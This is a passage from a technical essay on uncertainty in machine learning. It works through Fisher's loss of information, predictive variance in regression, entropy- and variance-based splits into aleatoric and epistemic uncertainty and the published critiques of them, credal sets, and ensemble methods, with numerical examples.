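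Osband and colleagues also had the methods choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. Methods with better joint predictions tended to choose better, while the quality of their marginal predictions did not correlate significantly with the results. These problems are deliberately simple, and the sampling method required far more computation to achieve its benefit.

*Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) argues that machine-learning applications need separate predictions for separate inputs more often than joint predictions. That is reasonable when each case leads to its own decision and nobody learns from the result. A doctor treating one patient today may need only the marginal probability. But a hospital manager deciding how many beds to reserve for the next hundred such patients needs to know whether an error in that probability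 would affect all hundred at once.

### Variance that grows away from the data

In regression, how much is lost depends on the input. If a learner keeps only the fitted coefficients and noise variance σ² from the earlier least-squares model, its plug-in prediction for a new case has variance σ², whatever the inputs x.

The fitted coefficients have errors of their own, with covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the table of training inputs. At the input x, those errors add σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x to the variance of the prediction error. The full variance is therefore

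σ²(1 + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x).

With a flat prior on the coefficients and a known noise variance, this is also the posterior predictive variance. The first term is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. The epistemic term is large where the training inputs provide little evidence about the prediction.

For a straight line with one input t, the second term equals σ² times 1/n plus the squared distance of t from the average training input, divided by the sum of those squared distances over the training data. Suppose there are ten training cases, with t = 1, 2, …, 10, and the noise variance is 1:

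| Input t | Plug-in variance | Full variance | New outcomes inside the plug-in 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1 | 1.10 | 94% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.35 | 91% |
| 20 | 1 | 3.65 | 70% |
| 40 | 1 | 15.53 | 38% |

The plug-in interval is nearly right in the middle of the data, but at t = 40 it misses most outcomes even though it is just as wide. The percentages are averages over repeated training samples.

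As with the coins, the loss is larger when we predict several outcomes together, because they share the same error in the fitted line. For the average of 100 new outcomes at t = 20, the plug-in calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.1. The correct figure is 1.63, because averaging reduces the noise but not the error in the line.

These corrections account only for the estimation gap. They assume the relationship is still a straight line at t = 40, where there are no data to check it. If the true curve bends after t = 10, even the full variance is too small.

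Anyone who fits a straight line can avoid the loss by keeping the four numbers in the matrix XᵀX along with the coefficients. This is much harder for a network, because the corresponding matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. A network with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries.

### Fisher's "loss of information"

Fisher (1925), in *Theory of statistical estimation*, developed a way to measure how much of the information in a sample is lost when an estimate replaces the data. *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (2008) reconstructs his method. The slope of the log-likelihood at the true parameter value varies from sample to sample, and its variance is the Fisher information in the data. The information lost is the variance that remains among samples with the same estimate, averaged over the possible estimates. If samples with the same estimate always have the same slope, no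 information is lost.

How much information is lost depends on which estimate is kept. For a large sample from a normal distribution with a known spread, the average preserves all the sample's information about the centre, while the median preserves only about 64%. Uusipaikka (2008), in *What Did Fisher Mean by An Estimate?*, recounts Fisher's example of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, for which using the sample average is equivalent to keeping one observation and discarding the rest.

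Fisher at first believed that the maximum-likelihood estimate always preserves all the information in the sample, but he soon realised that it does not. Under standard conditions, the loss levels off as the sample grows. *The Curved Exponential Family of Cylindrical Distributions* (2026) calculates the loss for one family of models and expresses it as an equivalent number of observations. Losing three observations' worth of information hardly matters in a sample of 10,000, but it can matter a good deal in a sample of ten.

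Fisher's remedy was to keep additional numbers, which he called ancillary statistics. The distribution of an ancillary statistic doesn't depend on the parameter, so by itself the statistic gives no information about the parameter's value. In Fisher's words, such statistics "tell us how good an estimate we have made of it."

For instance, suppose a scale's error is equally likely to be anything up to half a gram in either direction. Somebody weighs an object twice and gets 20.0 and 20.9 grams. The true weight must be within half a gram of both readings, so it lies between 20.4 and 20.5. If the readings had been 20.4 and 20.5, it could lie anywhere between 20.0 and 20.9. The midpoint, 20.45, is a natural estimate in both cases, but the second range is nine times as wide. The difference between the readings is ancillary, because it doesn't depend on the object's weight, only on the scale's errors.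 Someone who records only 20.45 can't tell which range applies.

*Optimal Relevant Subset Designs in Nonlinear Models* (2021) explains that taking the ancillary statistic into account can recover the lost information. It also warns that quoting the full data's information alongside the bare estimate overstates how much information the estimate contains.

Reducing each coin's tosses to the fraction of heads loses no information in Fisher's strict sense, provided that the analyst also knows the number of tosses, because the two together determine the whole likelihood. Information is lost when the analyst stores 0.5 without recording whether it came from 10 tosses or 1,000. The number of tosses acts as an ancillary statistic, since it gives no evidence about which way the coin is biased but strongly affects how far to trust the estimate.

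Uusipaikka argues that Fisher would not have regarded the bare 0.5 as a complete answer. On this reading, an estimate for Fisher was a summary of the data that came with its sampling distribution and was meant to show which parameter values are plausible. Fisher wrote that he had never practised "point estimation" in the sense of estimating without regard to precision. The philosopher Ian Hacking, whom Uusipaikka quotes, observed that Fisher's estimates from small samples are sets of numbers, only one of which looks like an ordinary estimate. A list of a network's fitted weights therefore omits the information about precision that Fisher's theory was meant to preserve.

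### What the curvature restores

Fisher's fullest answer was to keep the whole likelihood function and plot each parameter value's likelihood as a percentage of the maximum. If a coin lands heads in 5 of 10 tosses, a heads probability of 0.7 has 42% of the maximum likelihood, so it is still plausible. If a coin lands heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, the likelihood of 0.7 is about 10⁻³⁸ times the maximum, which effectively rules it out.

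However, a whole function is awkward to store and communicate. Breheny's lecture notes *Likelihood theory* (2025) present the location of the maximum as the most important single fact about the likelihood, and then turn to the curvature there. If the peak is sharply curved, the likelihood falls quickly on both sides, so few other values fit nearly as well. For a coin with a fitted heads probability of 0.5 after n tosses, the curvature of the log-likelihood is 4n. The standard error is one over the square root of this curvature, or 0.158 for 10 tosses and 0.016 for 1,000. The fitted probability and its standard error are therefore enough to distinguish a coin tossed 10 times from one tossed 1,000 times.

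The summary is only approximate when data are scarce. For the second coin, a bell curve with these standard errors gives ten further heads a chance of 0.0010, which is correct to four decimal places. For the first coin, it gives 0.015, nearly twice the exact 0.0085, partly because the bell curve includes probabilities of heads above 1, which are impossible.

The curvature also cannot show that a peak is lopsided. Uusipaikka fits an exponential distribution to the remission times of 21 leukaemia patients in a control group, which average 8.67. The usual 95% interval for the true mean, calculated from the curvature, runs from 5.0 to 12.4. The matching likelihood interval, which contains every value whose likelihood is at least 15% of the maximum, runs from 5.8 to 13.7. The curvature-based interval therefore includes low values that fit the data poorly and leaves out high ones that fit better.

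Omitting a distant second peak is more serious. Suppose an instrument measures the square of some quantity, and 100 readings with a noise standard deviation of 1 average 4. The likelihood has equally high peaks at 2 and −2. An analyst who finds the peak at 2 and measures its curvature gets a standard error of 0.025. That figure accurately describes the likelihood near 2 but doesn't reflect that −2 fits just as well. More readings would shrink the standard error without removing the second peak.

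Fisher wrote that ancillary statistics obtained by differentiating the likelihood are inadequate only because "they do not specify the function fully". Derivatives at one point describe the function near that point, and analysts rarely compute more than two of them.

A network's posterior has many peaks. Some are the reordered copies described earlier, but the networks at other peaks may compute different functions. Laplace's method approximates the posterior from the curvature around one trained network, so it leaves out all the other peaks.

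### Overconfidence after choosing a model

Analysts often choose the form of a model from the same data they then use to fit it. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues write in *Bayesian model averaging* (1999) that analysts typically select one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data. They warn that this makes conclusions overconfident and decisions riskier than people think. Draper addresses the same concern in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995).

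A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a clinic estimates the average blood pressure of two groups of patients, A and B, from samples of equal size with a known amount of noise. If the difference between the groups is statistically significant at the 5% level, the clinic reports separate averages. Otherwise it treats the groups as identical and reports one pooled average, with the narrower 95% interval that the larger sample seems to justify.

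If the true difference is twice the standard error of the estimated difference, the test misses it 48% of the time, and the clinic then pools the groups. Pooling shifts the estimate for group B toward group A by two standard errors of the pooled estimate, so the pooled interval contains group B's true average only 48% of the time. Across all cases, pooled and separate, the clinic's stated 95% intervals contain group B's true average about 73% of the time.

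Both models were reasonable, and the clinic used an ordinary rule to choose between them. The error arises because the reported interval does not account for the model the clinic rejected. In this example, the error is largest when the groups differ moderately. If they were identical, pooling would be correct, and if they differed greatly, the clinic would almost never pool them.

Developers of learned models make many such choices, including which inputs to use, how large to make the network and when to stop training. The final model's predictions do not show how close the alternatives came to being chosen.

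### Objections to the argument

The first step fails if there are enough data to break the ties. That happened with the second coin, whose plug-in prediction for ten tosses was nearly right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree that a consistent learner identifies h* in the limit, but add that for neural networks the uncertainty about h* tends to be high, especially when data are sparse. Even a million patient records may include only ten people with a certain rare condition. If a flexible model learns a separate rate for them, that rate is as uncertain as the first coin's heads probability. Rosso and colleagues' results suggest that typical deep-learning datasets do not remove this uncertainty, and in Young's two-region example no amount of the same kind of data breaks the tie.

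Another reply to the first step is that training does not choose at random among models that fit the data equally well. It tends to return simpler ones, as gradient descent returned small coefficients in Nakkiran's regressions. If simpler rules are more often right, the simpler of two models with the same fit is more likely to be right.

A preference of this kind acts like a prior, and it may be a good one, but a good prior only makes one model more probable, not certain. Suppose two models fit equally well, and the simpler one should get three times the weight of the other. The simpler model gives a patient a 10% chance of disease and the other gives 90%. The posterior predictive probability is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%, but training returns only the simpler model, which predicts 10%. The preference improves the choice of model, but the returned model doesn't show how probable the alternative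 was. The preference can also hide this uncertainty, because repeated training runs that share it will agree with each other whether or not it is right.

The second step is weaker where the tied models agree. For most people in Singh and Castillo's study, an official's choice among the 78 models made no difference. The conflicts were mostly near the cutoff, so a single model's scores gave some indication of where the others might disagree. This works only if the models' scores differ slightly. It would not help at the second hospital in the blood-marker example, where both models could be confident and still contradict each other.

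The third step still applies to a classifier that outputs probabilities, because those probabilities don't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The output would be 0.5 for both coins. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point with an image that a network assigns to two classes with equal probability. The image may be ambiguous, so that people labelling it would split evenly, or the network may have seen too few similar images to tell which class is right. If two people label the image independently, they have a 50% chance of agreeing in the first case. In the second case they will certainly agree, although nobody can yet predict on which label.

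An output probability can still be useful without showing which case applies. Osband and colleagues' single network was almost as good as the best method at predicting one label at a time. It did poorly only when predicting several labels together, because an ordinary classifier gives a probability for each input and cannot express how the outcomes depend on one another. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) notes that scoring joint predictions requires a model whose structure can express this dependence.

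The most serious objection is to the last step, because a single network can encode an average over many hypotheses. Suppose developers train a network to predict a coin's next toss from its past tosses, using many coins whose heads probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To minimise log loss, the network must learn to give heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing h heads in n tosses, which is the posterior predictive probability under a uniform prior.

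This network predicts 0.5 for both coins in the table, but a user can tell the coins apart by adding an imaginary head to each record and asking for the next prediction. The prediction rises to 7/13, or about 0.54, for the first coin and stays at about 0.50 for the second. By adding more heads one at a time, the user can also recover the chance of ten heads in a row, which is 0.0085 for the first coin and 0.0010 for the second. One set of weights can therefore reveal disagreement between hypotheses, so the conclusion holds only for models that predict each case without using the outcomes of others.

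Wen and colleagues give a reason to expect something similar in any system that learns continually. They prove that if a learner updates a fixed set of stored parameters as data arrive, it must retain much of the information about joint predictions to perform well, even if it is scored only on marginal predictions. For example, if a learner stored only 0.5 for each coin, that number would not determine how far its estimate should move after the next toss.

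The coin-reading network averages over the heads probabilities of coins like those in its training data, but it is itself one fitted model, so the original problem recurs. Other networks might match it on every coin the developers used but respond differently to a coin whose tosses depend on one another. The first network's predictions for such a coin would not show that these alternatives exist.

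## How are the two kinds of uncertainty measured, and can they be separated?

A single fitted model can't show disagreement between models, so measuring it requires several models, either drawn from a posterior or trained separately, with a weight for each. The usual measures compare the uncertainty of the models' weighted average prediction with the uncertainty in their separate predictions, and count the difference as epistemic.

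### Splitting entropy and variance

For one input, let p_h(y) be the probability that model h gives to outcome y, and let w_h be the model's weight. The averaged prediction is p̄(y) = Σ_h w_h p_h(y), and its entropy measures total uncertainty:

H(p̄) = −Σ_y p̄(y) log p̄(y) = −Σ_h w_h Σ_y p_h(y) log p̄(y).

The models' average entropy has the same form, with log p_h(y) in place of log p̄(y). Subtracting it from the total leaves

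H(p̄) − Σ_h w_h H(p_h) = Σ_h w_h Σ_y p_h(y) log [p_h(y) / p̄(y)].

The right-hand side, the mutual-information term, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the models' predictions from the averaged prediction. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when all the models agree. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes this as arguably the most common entropy-based approach in machine learning.

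Someone who learned which model was right would still face the entropy of that model's prediction, so the average entropy across models serves as the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the expected reduction in their uncertainty from learning which model was right, so it serves as the epistemic part.

Variance is the usual measure for numerical outcomes. The total variance equals the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their mean predictions. In the straight-line regression, the total variance of 3.65 at t = 20 consisted of 1 from noise and 2.65 from uncertainty about the line.

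The same rule works for yes/no outcomes, where a model that gives probability p implies an outcome variance of p(1 − p). If p̄ is the average of p across models, the average of p(1 − p) is p̄ minus the average of p², and the variance of p is the average of p² minus p̄². They add up to p̄(1 − p̄), the variance of the outcome under the averaged prediction.

Consider two pairs of equally weighted models that both average to 0.5. The entropies are in nats:

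| Models' probabilities | Total entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total variance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Under both measures, all of the agreeing pair's uncertainty is due to noise. For the conflicting pair, 53% of the entropy is epistemic, compared with 64% of the variance.

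Entropy is awkward for continuous outcomes because it depends on the units. A Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has an entropy of −0.88 nats, but the same error expressed in millimetres has an entropy of 6.02 nats. The mutual-information term stays the same because a change of units shifts the total entropy and the average entropy by the same amount.

### Conflict is not the same as ignorance

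Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the entropy split but dispute what it measures. They list properties that a measure of uncertainty ought to have. For example, epistemic uncertainty should be highest when every possible probability is equally likely, which is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. The mutual-information term fails this test, as four states of knowledge about a coin show:

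| What somebody knows about the coin | Total | Average entropy | Mutual-information term |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Nothing (every heads probability equally likely) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Its heads probability is 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| It has two heads or two tails | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Somebody who knows nothing about the coin scores 0.193 nats, about half the score of somebody who has narrowed the heads probability to two values. The highest score goes to the person who knows that a single toss will reveal the heads probability. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the term measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. Variance has the same problem, since its epistemic part is 0.083, 0.16 and 0.25 in the last three rows.

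However, two of the listed properties can conflict. Wimmer and colleagues also want epistemic uncertainty to rise, or at least not fall, when the models' probabilities spread out around the same average. Moving every heads probability to 0 or 1 without changing its average turns complete ignorance into the coin with two heads or two tails. For instance, 0.3 becomes 1 with a weight of 30% and 0 with a weight of 70%. If spreading must always raise the score, this coin must score higher than complete ignorance, which contradicts the requirement that ignorance score highest. If spreading only must not lower the score, ignorance can at best tie with this coin.

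The mutual-information term rises as predictions spread out around a fixed average, because entropy is concave. Wimmer and colleagues report a violation, but the average also changes in their example, from 0.7 to 0.5. The term is therefore a consistent measure of disagreement, but its low score for complete ignorance is a reason not to treat it as anything more.

They also ask that the score stay the same if all the models' probabilities shift together. The mutual-information term is 0.020 for models at 0.4 and 0.6 but 0.075 for models at 0.8 and 1.0, while the variance of the probabilities is 0.01 for both pairs. Which measure is better depends on how mistakes are penalized. Under log loss, a prediction of 1.0 is far riskier than one of 0.8, because the loss is infinite if the outcome doesn't occur, so the gap between 0.8 and 1.0 matters more than the gap between 0.4 and 0.6.

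Wimmer and colleagues' objection to requiring the two parts to add up to the total is harder to answer. An ideal measure would give total and epistemic uncertainty the same maximum value before any data arrive. If the parts must add up, the aleatoric part would then be zero, even for a fair coin. The entropy split avoids this only by reporting the noise as 0.500 nats, an average over all possible coins. The actual noise is 0.693 nats if the coin is fair and zero if it has two heads. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the average entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise.

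### Estimates of what more data would remove

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors by treating both terms as estimates. The average entropy estimates the prediction's entropy after unlimited data, and the mutual-information term estimates how much the entropy will fall by then. If the data eventually single out one model and the prior describes the coins correctly, these estimates are right on average over many coins, but they can be far off for a particular coin.

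The next table applies this to a fair coin, starting from a uniform prior. The last column gives the actual fall in entropy, which is the prediction's present entropy minus the 0.693 nats of a fair toss:

| Tosses so far | Total | Average entropy | Estimated fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 1 head in 1 | 0.637 | 0.500 | 0.137 | −0.057 |
| 5 heads in 10 | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.040 | 0 |
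| 500 heads in 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0005 | 0 |

After seeing one head from a fair coin, the learner predicts another head with probability 2/3. The mutual-information term is 0.137 nats, which is the amount of uncertainty that more tosses are expected to remove. More tosses will instead add 0.057 nats, because a prediction of 2/3 is too confident for a fair coin. The estimate becomes accurate only when there is little uncertainty left to remove.

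Bickford Smith and colleagues ran simulations of this kind with a fair coin and with normally distributed numbers, using 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. They could compute the posterior exactly, and the true distribution was among the candidates, so limited data was the only source of error. For neural networks, approximate posteriors and wrong assumptions add further errors. They say that in some earlier experiments, including one by Wimmer and colleagues, assuming that all the current entropy was removable would have been more accurate than using the mutual-information term.

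In the simulations, the term was a better estimate of how much the next observation would narrow the posterior over the model's parameters. That may be why it is useful for choosing which case to label next, even when it is a poor forecast of what unlimited data would achieve.

### Starting from the decision

Instead of choosing between entropy and variance in advance, Bickford Smith and colleagues start with a decision and a loss. Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y. The uncertainty in a prediction p is the expected loss of the action that looks best under it:

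U(p) = min_a E[ℓ(a, Y)], where Y follows p.

If the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, the best choice is the mean and U is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is log loss, the best choice is p itself and U is the entropy. Other actions and losses lead to other measures.

The reducible part is U now minus the expected value of U after more data. Calculating it requires a loss, a learning method and a plan for collecting data. The plan matters because, in Young's hidden-bit example, data from the usual region never reduced the uncertainty about the bit. The definition also applies to learning methods that have no posterior.

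Suppose a clinic loses 1 if it treats a healthy patient and 4 if it leaves an ill one untreated. It should treat whenever the probability of illness is above 0.2. Each pair of models below has equal weights and an average of 0.5, so the clinic treats at an expected loss of 0.50. The last column assumes that further data would reveal which model is right:

| Models' probabilities | Epistemic part of entropy | Epistemic part of variance | Reducible part of the clinic's loss |
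|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.082 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The models at 0.7 and 0.3 disagree, but both predictions are above the 0.2 treatment threshold, so the clinic would treat the patient whichever was right. With models at 0.9 and 0.1, the clinic would treat if it learned that 0.9 was correct and withhold treatment if it learned that 0.1 was correct. Its expected loss would be 0.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, an average of 0.25.

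The reducible part has an exact definition, but in practice nobody can compute it exactly. The learner has to simulate future data with its present model and usually has to approximate how it would learn from them. Both approximations tend to get worse the further ahead it looks. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the benefit of a limited amount of new data and focusing less on how the uncertainty would divide with infinite data. They add that a model's own uncertainty doesn't reliably show whether to trust it, so developers must also test its predictions against real outcomes.

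Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, build on this work and show what the familiar splits leave out. They reverse the usual way of scoring a model: they draw an outcome from a randomly chosen model and score the true distribution against it. For a yes/no outcome with true probability p and squared loss, the expected score is

(p̄ − p)² + variance of the models' probabilities + average of the models' own variances.

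The last two terms are the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the variance split. With log loss, the same procedure gives the mutual-information term and the average entropy. On this view, entropy and variance measures differ because they come from different losses, and neither has to be right for every purpose.

The remaining term, (p̄ − p)², is the bias of the averaged prediction. If the models predict 0.9 and 0.1 and the true probability is 0.2, the score is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.34. A developer can calculate the last two terms from the models alone, but needs the true probability to calculate the first.

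Alamri and colleagues also argue that whether the same disagreement is labelled epistemic or aleatoric can depend on the predictor in use. If the clinic will deploy one of the two models at random, the 0.368 nats of disagreement between their predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 count as epistemic. If it deploys their average as a single predictor, the entropy is 0.693 nats, which people would conventionally call aleatoric. But averaging doesn't show which model is right. If epistemic uncertainty means doubt about the right predictor, the 0.368 nats are still epistemic, although the average hides them.

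### How bias turns into apparent noise

Networks for regression often output two numbers for each input, a mean and a noise variance. Training sets the variance to match the squared distance between the outcomes and the predicted mean. That distance includes any systematic error in the mean, so at input x the fitted variance tends towards

σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²,

where σ² is the true noise variance, f is the true mean and f̂ is the predicted mean. If the noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is consistently off by 0.3, the network reports a noise variance of 0.10, ten times too high. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman make this the first of their two main objections in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation*. A user who takes the inflated figure for noise may conclude that nothing can be done, although a better model would remove most of it.

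They also object that the methods capture only part of the variance between models. Because a fitted network depends on both the sample and the random choices in training, the variance of its prediction is the sum of two parts:

- the variance across random starts on the same data, averaged over possible datasets;
- the variance across datasets of the prediction averaged over random starts.

The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement can reflect only the variance across random starts.

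To test this, Jiménez and colleagues generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. Because they knew the source, they could draw 20 separate datasets and train ten networks on each. The variance across these 200 networks served as a reference. They then gave several methods one dataset at a time and compared the epistemic variance each one reported, averaged over five runs:

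| Method | Variance with 100 examples | Variance with 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace's method | 4.211 | 0.487 |

The deep ensemble's estimate of epistemic variance was about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 examples and less than a third with 500. On the left of the curve, where it missed the oscillations, its estimates were high for noise and low for epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the truth. With 100 examples, its average bias was 0.147, so its mean squared bias was at least 0.022, about three times its estimate of epistemic variance.

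The missing variance across datasets probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. In the reference networks, random starts accounted for more of the variance than the choice of dataset at almost every point, so an ensemble that captured all the variance from random starts should have come closer. Differences in training length may have contributed, since the reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data and the ensembles for 50, 250 or 500.

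In the results Jiménez and colleagues report, the last three methods in the table, which approximate a posterior over the weights, give estimates above the reference with 100 examples, and two of them still do with 500. This contradicts their statement that the estimates of all the methods fall below the reference. They attribute the high values to a failure to learn the curve. This is plausible for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weights from the posterior, because with 100 examples its estimate of the noise standard deviation was off by 7.87 on average, compared with 0.235 for the deep ensemble.

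The reference measures how much predictions would vary if the model were retrained on newly collected samples, whereas a posterior describes what remains uncertain given the current sample. The reference is therefore also an imperfect target for a posterior. The two agree in regular models with plenty of data, but they may differ for a network trained on 100 examples.

A test on New York taxi trips gave a milder result. Jiménez and colleagues divided 1.2 million trips into 100 separate parts and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. The reference variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from random starts and 0.0033 from the choice of data. For a deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips, the estimated variance was 0.0083, close to the part due to random starts alone.

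### Do the two estimates move separately?

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often vary together from case to case, although one might expect them to vary independently if they measured different things. A 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, cited by Jiménez and colleagues, found the two to be highly correlated. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that such entanglement arises because both are inaccurate estimates from finite data.

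But correlation alone does not show that a method has failed, because the true quantities can be correlated too. In least-squares regression, the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the predictive variance are both proportional to the noise variance σ². They are therefore perfectly correlated across problems with the same inputs and different noise levels, even though the formula separates them exactly. A better test is to change one cause of uncertainty and check whether the corresponding estimate changes.

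Wimmer and colleagues estimated aleatoric uncertainty in image classifiers, using either deep ensembles of ten networks or Laplace's method. They increased the training data from 1% to 100% of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The noise in the images was the same throughout, so the estimate should not have fallen as data were added, but in three of the four combinations of method and dataset it started too high and fell. Networks trained on little data tend to make less confident predictions, which raises the average entropy used to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

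They then reduced the resolution of the images, at one setting to 3 × 3 pixels. The aleatoric estimates generally rose, as expected. The epistemic estimates mostly stayed very low, even when accuracy collapsed.

In another experiment, the classifiers learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then had to classify nearly square shapes. Wimmer and colleagues expected the uncertainty to be mainly aleatoric. The deep ensemble's estimates roughly matched this expectation, while Laplace's method classed most of the uncertainty as epistemic. Laplace's method was arguably closer to the truth, because a rectangle slightly taller than it is wide still belongs to the tall class. The Bayes predictor would classify it correctly, and the classifiers were uncertain only because they had seen no such shapes in training.

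Both methods gave higher uncertainty estimates for random polygons, which belong to neither class. With Laplace's method, almost only the epistemic estimate rose, while the ensemble's epistemic and aleatoric estimates both rose. The total from Laplace's method was also roughly five times the ensemble's. How a developer obtains the models can therefore affect both the total uncertainty estimate and its split between epistemic and aleatoric, even when accuracy is similar.

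The number of models also matters. Wimmer and colleagues note that ensembles of large networks usually have only five to ten members, so they are likely to miss less probable hypotheses. The mutual-information term for five equally weighted models cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, whereas the entropy of a prediction over 1,000 classes can reach 6.91 nats.

### Keeping a set of distributions

Some of these problems come from using a single second-order distribution. A flat distribution over a coin's heads probability could mean that someone knows nothing about the coin, or that they know it came from a bag in which every heads probability is equally common. Researchers who want to distinguish these states use a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions with no weights on its members.

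One way to build such a set is to start with many priors and update each by Bayes' rule. For a coin, each prior could carry as much weight as two imaginary tosses, divided between heads and tails in any proportion. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss then ranges from h/(n + 2) to (h + 2)/(n + 2). The range is 0 to 1 before any tosses, 0.417 to 0.583 after 5 heads in 10 tosses, and 0.499 to 0.501 after 500 heads in 1,000. The predictions for a single toss now differ between the two coins, although both have a fitted value of 0.5.

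*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* compares ways to turn credal sets into numbers. The highest entropy of any distribution in the set measures total uncertainty, and the lowest can measure the aleatoric part. The generalised Hartley measure, which grows with the range of possibilities left open, can measure the epistemic part. For a yes/no outcome, it is the width of the probability interval times log 2:

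| Heads probability | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy | Hartley measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.555 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Complete ignorance now receives the highest epistemic score, as Wimmer and colleagues wanted. But the coin with either two heads or two tails receives the same score, because the Hartley measure depends only on the ends of the interval. The lowest entropy and the Hartley measure also need not add up to the total. In the middle row, their sum exceeds it by 0.187 nats. To make the parts add up, researchers have to obtain one by subtracting the other from the total.

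The paper's experiments used random forests with ten trees each. The classifiers could decline to predict their most uncertain cases, so a good uncertainty measure should raise accuracy on the rest. For total uncertainty, credal and Bayesian measures performed almost identically. The Hartley measure did better than the mutual-information term as an epistemic score, and the lowest entropy did better than the average entropy as an aleatoric score. The parts obtained by subtraction performed poorly. This test shows which scores help find mistakes, but not which score measures ignorance correctly, because both noise and ignorance cause mistakes.

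Credal sets require more computation. In the forest experiments, finding the highest and lowest entropy meant solving an optimisation problem for every new case. The Hartley measure requires a separate optimisation for each subset of the classes, and ten classes have 1,024 subsets.

Someone must also choose how wide to make the set of priors. In the experiments, each tree's prior weight could range from half to twice its equal share. If two models fit equally well and predict 0.9 and 0.1, this rule gives an averaged probability between 0.3 and 0.7. A factor of four widens the range to between 0.2 and 0.8. The researchers used two as a default and left how to choose the factor for later work. Including every possible prior would not work, because some are so extreme that no amount of data can outweigh them, and the interval would never shrink.

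A set can also leave a decision open. If the probability of illness lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the clinic should treat at one end of that range and not at the other, so it needs another rule, such as avoiding the worst possible loss. If all the models in the collection share a bias, every average of them may share it too.

### Uses that survive the objections

The best-supported use of these measures is to rank predictions by total uncertainty so that a person can check the most doubtful ones, which doesn't require separating the two kinds. Total uncertainty gave fairly sensible results in Wimmer and colleagues' experiments, and in the forest experiments it worked equally well with Bayesian and credal measures. The ranking still has to be checked against real outcomes, because a shared bias can make a wrong prediction look certain.

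The mutual-information term is still a useful measure of disagreement. A high value means that models with substantial weight disagree about a case, which is a good reason to look for information that could decide between them. Houlsby and colleagues proposed the split in 2011 as a way to choose which cases people should label. A low value is much weaker evidence, since the models may share a bias or there may be too few of them. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower limits on reducible uncertainty. But their results for Laplace's method and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo suggest that even this may not be safe, because a poor approximation to the posterior can make the estimate far too high.

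The average entropy is a poor basis for deciding that a model has reached the limit set by noise, because it can also be high when the networks have seen too little data or miss the pattern. A developer can test this more directly by training on growing portions of the data and measuring the loss on held-out cases. If the loss is still falling, more data of the same kind will probably help. If it has levelled off, the developer still needs to try other inputs or another kind of model before concluding that the remaining loss is due to noise.

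## Can averaging or training several models keep what one model loses?

The models used to measure disagreement would ideally come from the posterior, but nobody can calculate a neural network's posterior exactly. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) attributes this to the "evidence", the integral of prior times likelihood over all possible weights. Dividing prior times likelihood by the evidence gives the posterior. A computer can evaluate prior times likelihood at one setting of the weights, but the integral covers every combination of what may be millions of weights.

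Practical methods therefore average the predictions of a limited number M of settings. They differ in how they choose the settings, and so in how much of the near-optimal set they keep.

### How each method chooses its models

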